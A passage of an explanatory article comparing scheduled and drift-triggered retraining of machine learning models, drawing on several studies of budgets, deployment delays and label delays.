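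The 27% threshold was probably too low for static models. The normal error rate of 23.8% is close to the roughly 23% error rate of the models that updated on every example, but static models on the fixed schedule were wrong about 29% of the time after abrupt or gradual drift. If a new static model's error rate rarely fell below 27%, the condition for retraining was almost always met, as probably happened with the 75% accuracy limit in the Modyn experiments.

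A longer deployment delay improved the trigger's accuracy under abrupt drift. With a delay of 520 cases, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the trigger could no longer fire again at once. The trigger used an average of 3.7 retrainings before the drift and had 4.2 left for afterwards. The schedule averaged 70.3% and varied by less than a percentage point across delays, so the trigger did at least as well at the longest delay. A compulsory wait between retrainings, like PILOT's 100 hours, might have given the same benefit without slowing deployment.

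ADWIN had the opposite problem and rarely fired. Under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget, even with static models. The formula may explain this. If the error rate climbs from 24% to 50% over 1,000 cases, the two halves of a 500-case window differ by only about 7 points, far below the required 23.5. An abrupt rise of 26 points barely exceeds that threshold, which fits Dasari's finding that ADWIN used its whole budget on some random streams and detected nothing on others.

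The window size may be to blame. If 500 was an upper limit, it removed ADWIN's main advantage, a window that can grow while nothing changes. With 5,000 older cases and 500 newer ones, a gap of about 13 points would be enough for ADWIN to detect a change, and the gradual drift would reach that gap before the drift was complete.

The delay also reduced the number of retrainings the schedule carried out. With a budget of 20, a retraining was due every 500 cases, but a new model takes 520 cases to go into service. Every second retraining came due while the previous one was still in progress, and the simulator skipped it, leaving about 10. An interval of 525 cases would have allowed 19. Teams can check for this problem by comparing their retraining interval with their total delay.

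### Datasets that failed the screening

Dasari considered five real datasets and rejected three. To qualify, a dataset needed a task that a model could learn, a change over time, and a resulting loss of performance in at least three separate streams.

One of the rejected datasets contains 590,000 card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests found that 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted between the earlier and the later half, but the models lost no performance in some streams, and the losses in others were inconsistent. A trigger that monitored the inputs would have started retrainings with little or no benefit. ADWIN, which monitored the errors, did no better. Because fraud is rare, the error rate fluctuated so much that ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms before the drift in 51 of 54 trial settings.

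Another dataset, from a wind farm, had too few separate periods to compare. The last, from pump sensors, was so easy that models were at least 99.97% accurate before and after the drift.

The screening made the experiment informative, but it also favoured the schedule. A frozen model failed badly on every remaining dataset, so frequent retraining was always worthwhile. On the card payments, a schedule would have used up its budget for little benefit.

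### Amazon's simulation, in which the trigger won

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, reached the opposite conclusion. They describe a commercial monitoring service and use a small simulation to show the value of retraining only when needed. The model predicts a number y from a single input x, where the true relation is y = ax + b. After every 100 examples, the simulation adds random amounts with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to a and b.

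Nigenda and colleagues compared a policy that retrained at regular intervals with one that retrained when the model's typical error over the last 100 examples passed a threshold. They ran both many times with random intervals and thresholds, and plotted each run's error against its number of retrainings. For the same number of retrainings, the triggered policy had clearly lower errors.

The setup removes everything that hurt the triggers in Dasari's experiment. The labels contain no noise, and each retraining instantly gives the model the exact values of a and b. The error stays at zero until the next change, so the trigger can't fire by accident. The simulation also has no budget, so a threshold that is too low only leads to more retrainings. Some changes are large and others tiny, so a policy based on the errors can skip the tiny ones.

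### RCCDA, a policy built for a budget

A trigger can also control its own spending. Piaseczny and colleagues presented such a policy, *RCCDA*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It keeps a running debt that measures how far it has overspent. If the budget allows one update every ten steps on average, the debt changes as follows:

new debt = old debt + 1 (if the model was updated) − 0.1, but never below 0

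The policy updates the model when 10 × estimated gain is at least the debt plus 0.4. It estimates the gain from how far the current loss is above the lowest loss so far and how much the loss has risen since the last step. If the estimated gain stayed at 0.5, ten times the gain would be 5, and the policy would update six times in a row, bringing the debt to 5.4. It would then have to wait for the debt to fall. In practice the updates would also reduce the loss and therefore the estimated gain. A false alarm early in the stream does little harm, because the debt clears within nine steps.

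Piaseczny and colleagues tested the policy on images whose style changed over 250 steps, for example from photographs to cartoons. The table gives average accuracy on one set of images. The simple trigger updates the model when the loss is 10% above its highest value in the last 40 steps, if enough budget has accumulated.

| Change in style | RCCDA | Fixed schedule | Simple trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
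| Sudden, at fixed times | 72.8% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
| Slow | 72.0% | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| In repeated waves | 67.0% | 61.0% | 54.5% |
| Sudden, at random times | 73.0% | 55.3% | 58.4% |

RCCDA beat the fixed schedule in all 19 combinations of dataset and drift reported at the standard budgets. The simple trigger beat the schedule in only six, which supports Dasari's finding that a plain threshold on the error is often worse than a schedule.

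RCCDA came out ahead, but Piaseczny and colleagues tuned the two weights in its gain estimate separately for each dataset and drift pattern, while the simple trigger used the same settings throughout. An operator doesn't know the drift pattern in advance.

### What could explain the conflict

The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Dasari | Nigenda and colleagues | *RCCDA* |
|---|---|---|---|
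| Signal for the trigger | Errors on the last 200 cases, one per step | Errors on the last 100 cases, without label noise | Loss on a fresh labelled sample at every step |
| Budget | 5, 10 or 20, all available from the start | No limit | Builds up over time |
| One retraining | A new model from recent data | A perfect model | A few small learning steps |
| Deployment delay | 11 to 520 cases in the main runs | None | None |

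The quality of the signal probably matters most for false alarms. In the image experiment above, RCCDA measured its loss at every step on 256 labelled images from the current mix, so it detected a change immediately. Dasari's triggers received one new label per step and needed dozens to distinguish a change from chance.

Timing matters more when each retraining is small. An image model needs many small updates in quick succession after a sudden change, and a schedule that allows one every ten steps can't provide them. In the Dasari study, one full retraining on new data recovers most of the lost performance, and a fixed schedule runs it soon enough.

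Theory also favours training heavily soon after a change, if the operator knows when it happened. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, de Veciana and colleagues) proves that the best policy trains at full speed straight after a sudden change if the expected remaining time until the next change never grows as time passes. In one simulated example, this cut the average loss by up to 72% compared with spreading the same training budget evenly. If the expected remaining time does grow, because some changes are brief and others last for years, it is better to wait and see whether the new situation lasts. The proof assumes that a detector reports each change with negligible delay, which neither of Dasari's triggers could do.

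### Limits, and a test with real delays

Dasari tested only a linear model and notes that the results might differ for large networks, which train longer and respond differently to new data. The significance tests on real data have little power because each real dataset has only three streams. Each retraining uses one unit of the budget, whatever its size. The comparison does not reward unused budget, whereas the cost formula of Regol and colleagues would count ADWIN's unused retrainings as a saving.

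The most serious limitation is the assumption that labels arrive immediately, because both triggers depend on errors. Simonetto and colleagues tested schedules and detectors with realistic delays on 1.09 million transactions from BGL BNP Paribas, where labels take about ten days and a new model needs four more weeks of checks. They tuned the detectors on earlier data and compared policies by their number of retrainings. With up to seven retrainings over the test period, the fixed schedule was best. Between seven and 22, neither approach had a clear advantage. Above 22, detectors that monitor errors matched the schedule with fewer retrainings, and one performed better with 32 retrainings than the best schedule did with 136.

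The bank's results agree with the Dasari study when few retrainings are allowed, and they suggest that triggers become useful when a team can retrain more often. When Simonetto and colleagues included delays, settings that had been among the best without them often no longer were. On a smaller dataset of electricity prices, with the bank's total delay of 38 days, no schedule or detector beat the original model. When they cut the total delay to ten days, detectors that monitor errors gave the best results from 12 retrainings upwards, but with fewer than 12 it was still best never to retrain.
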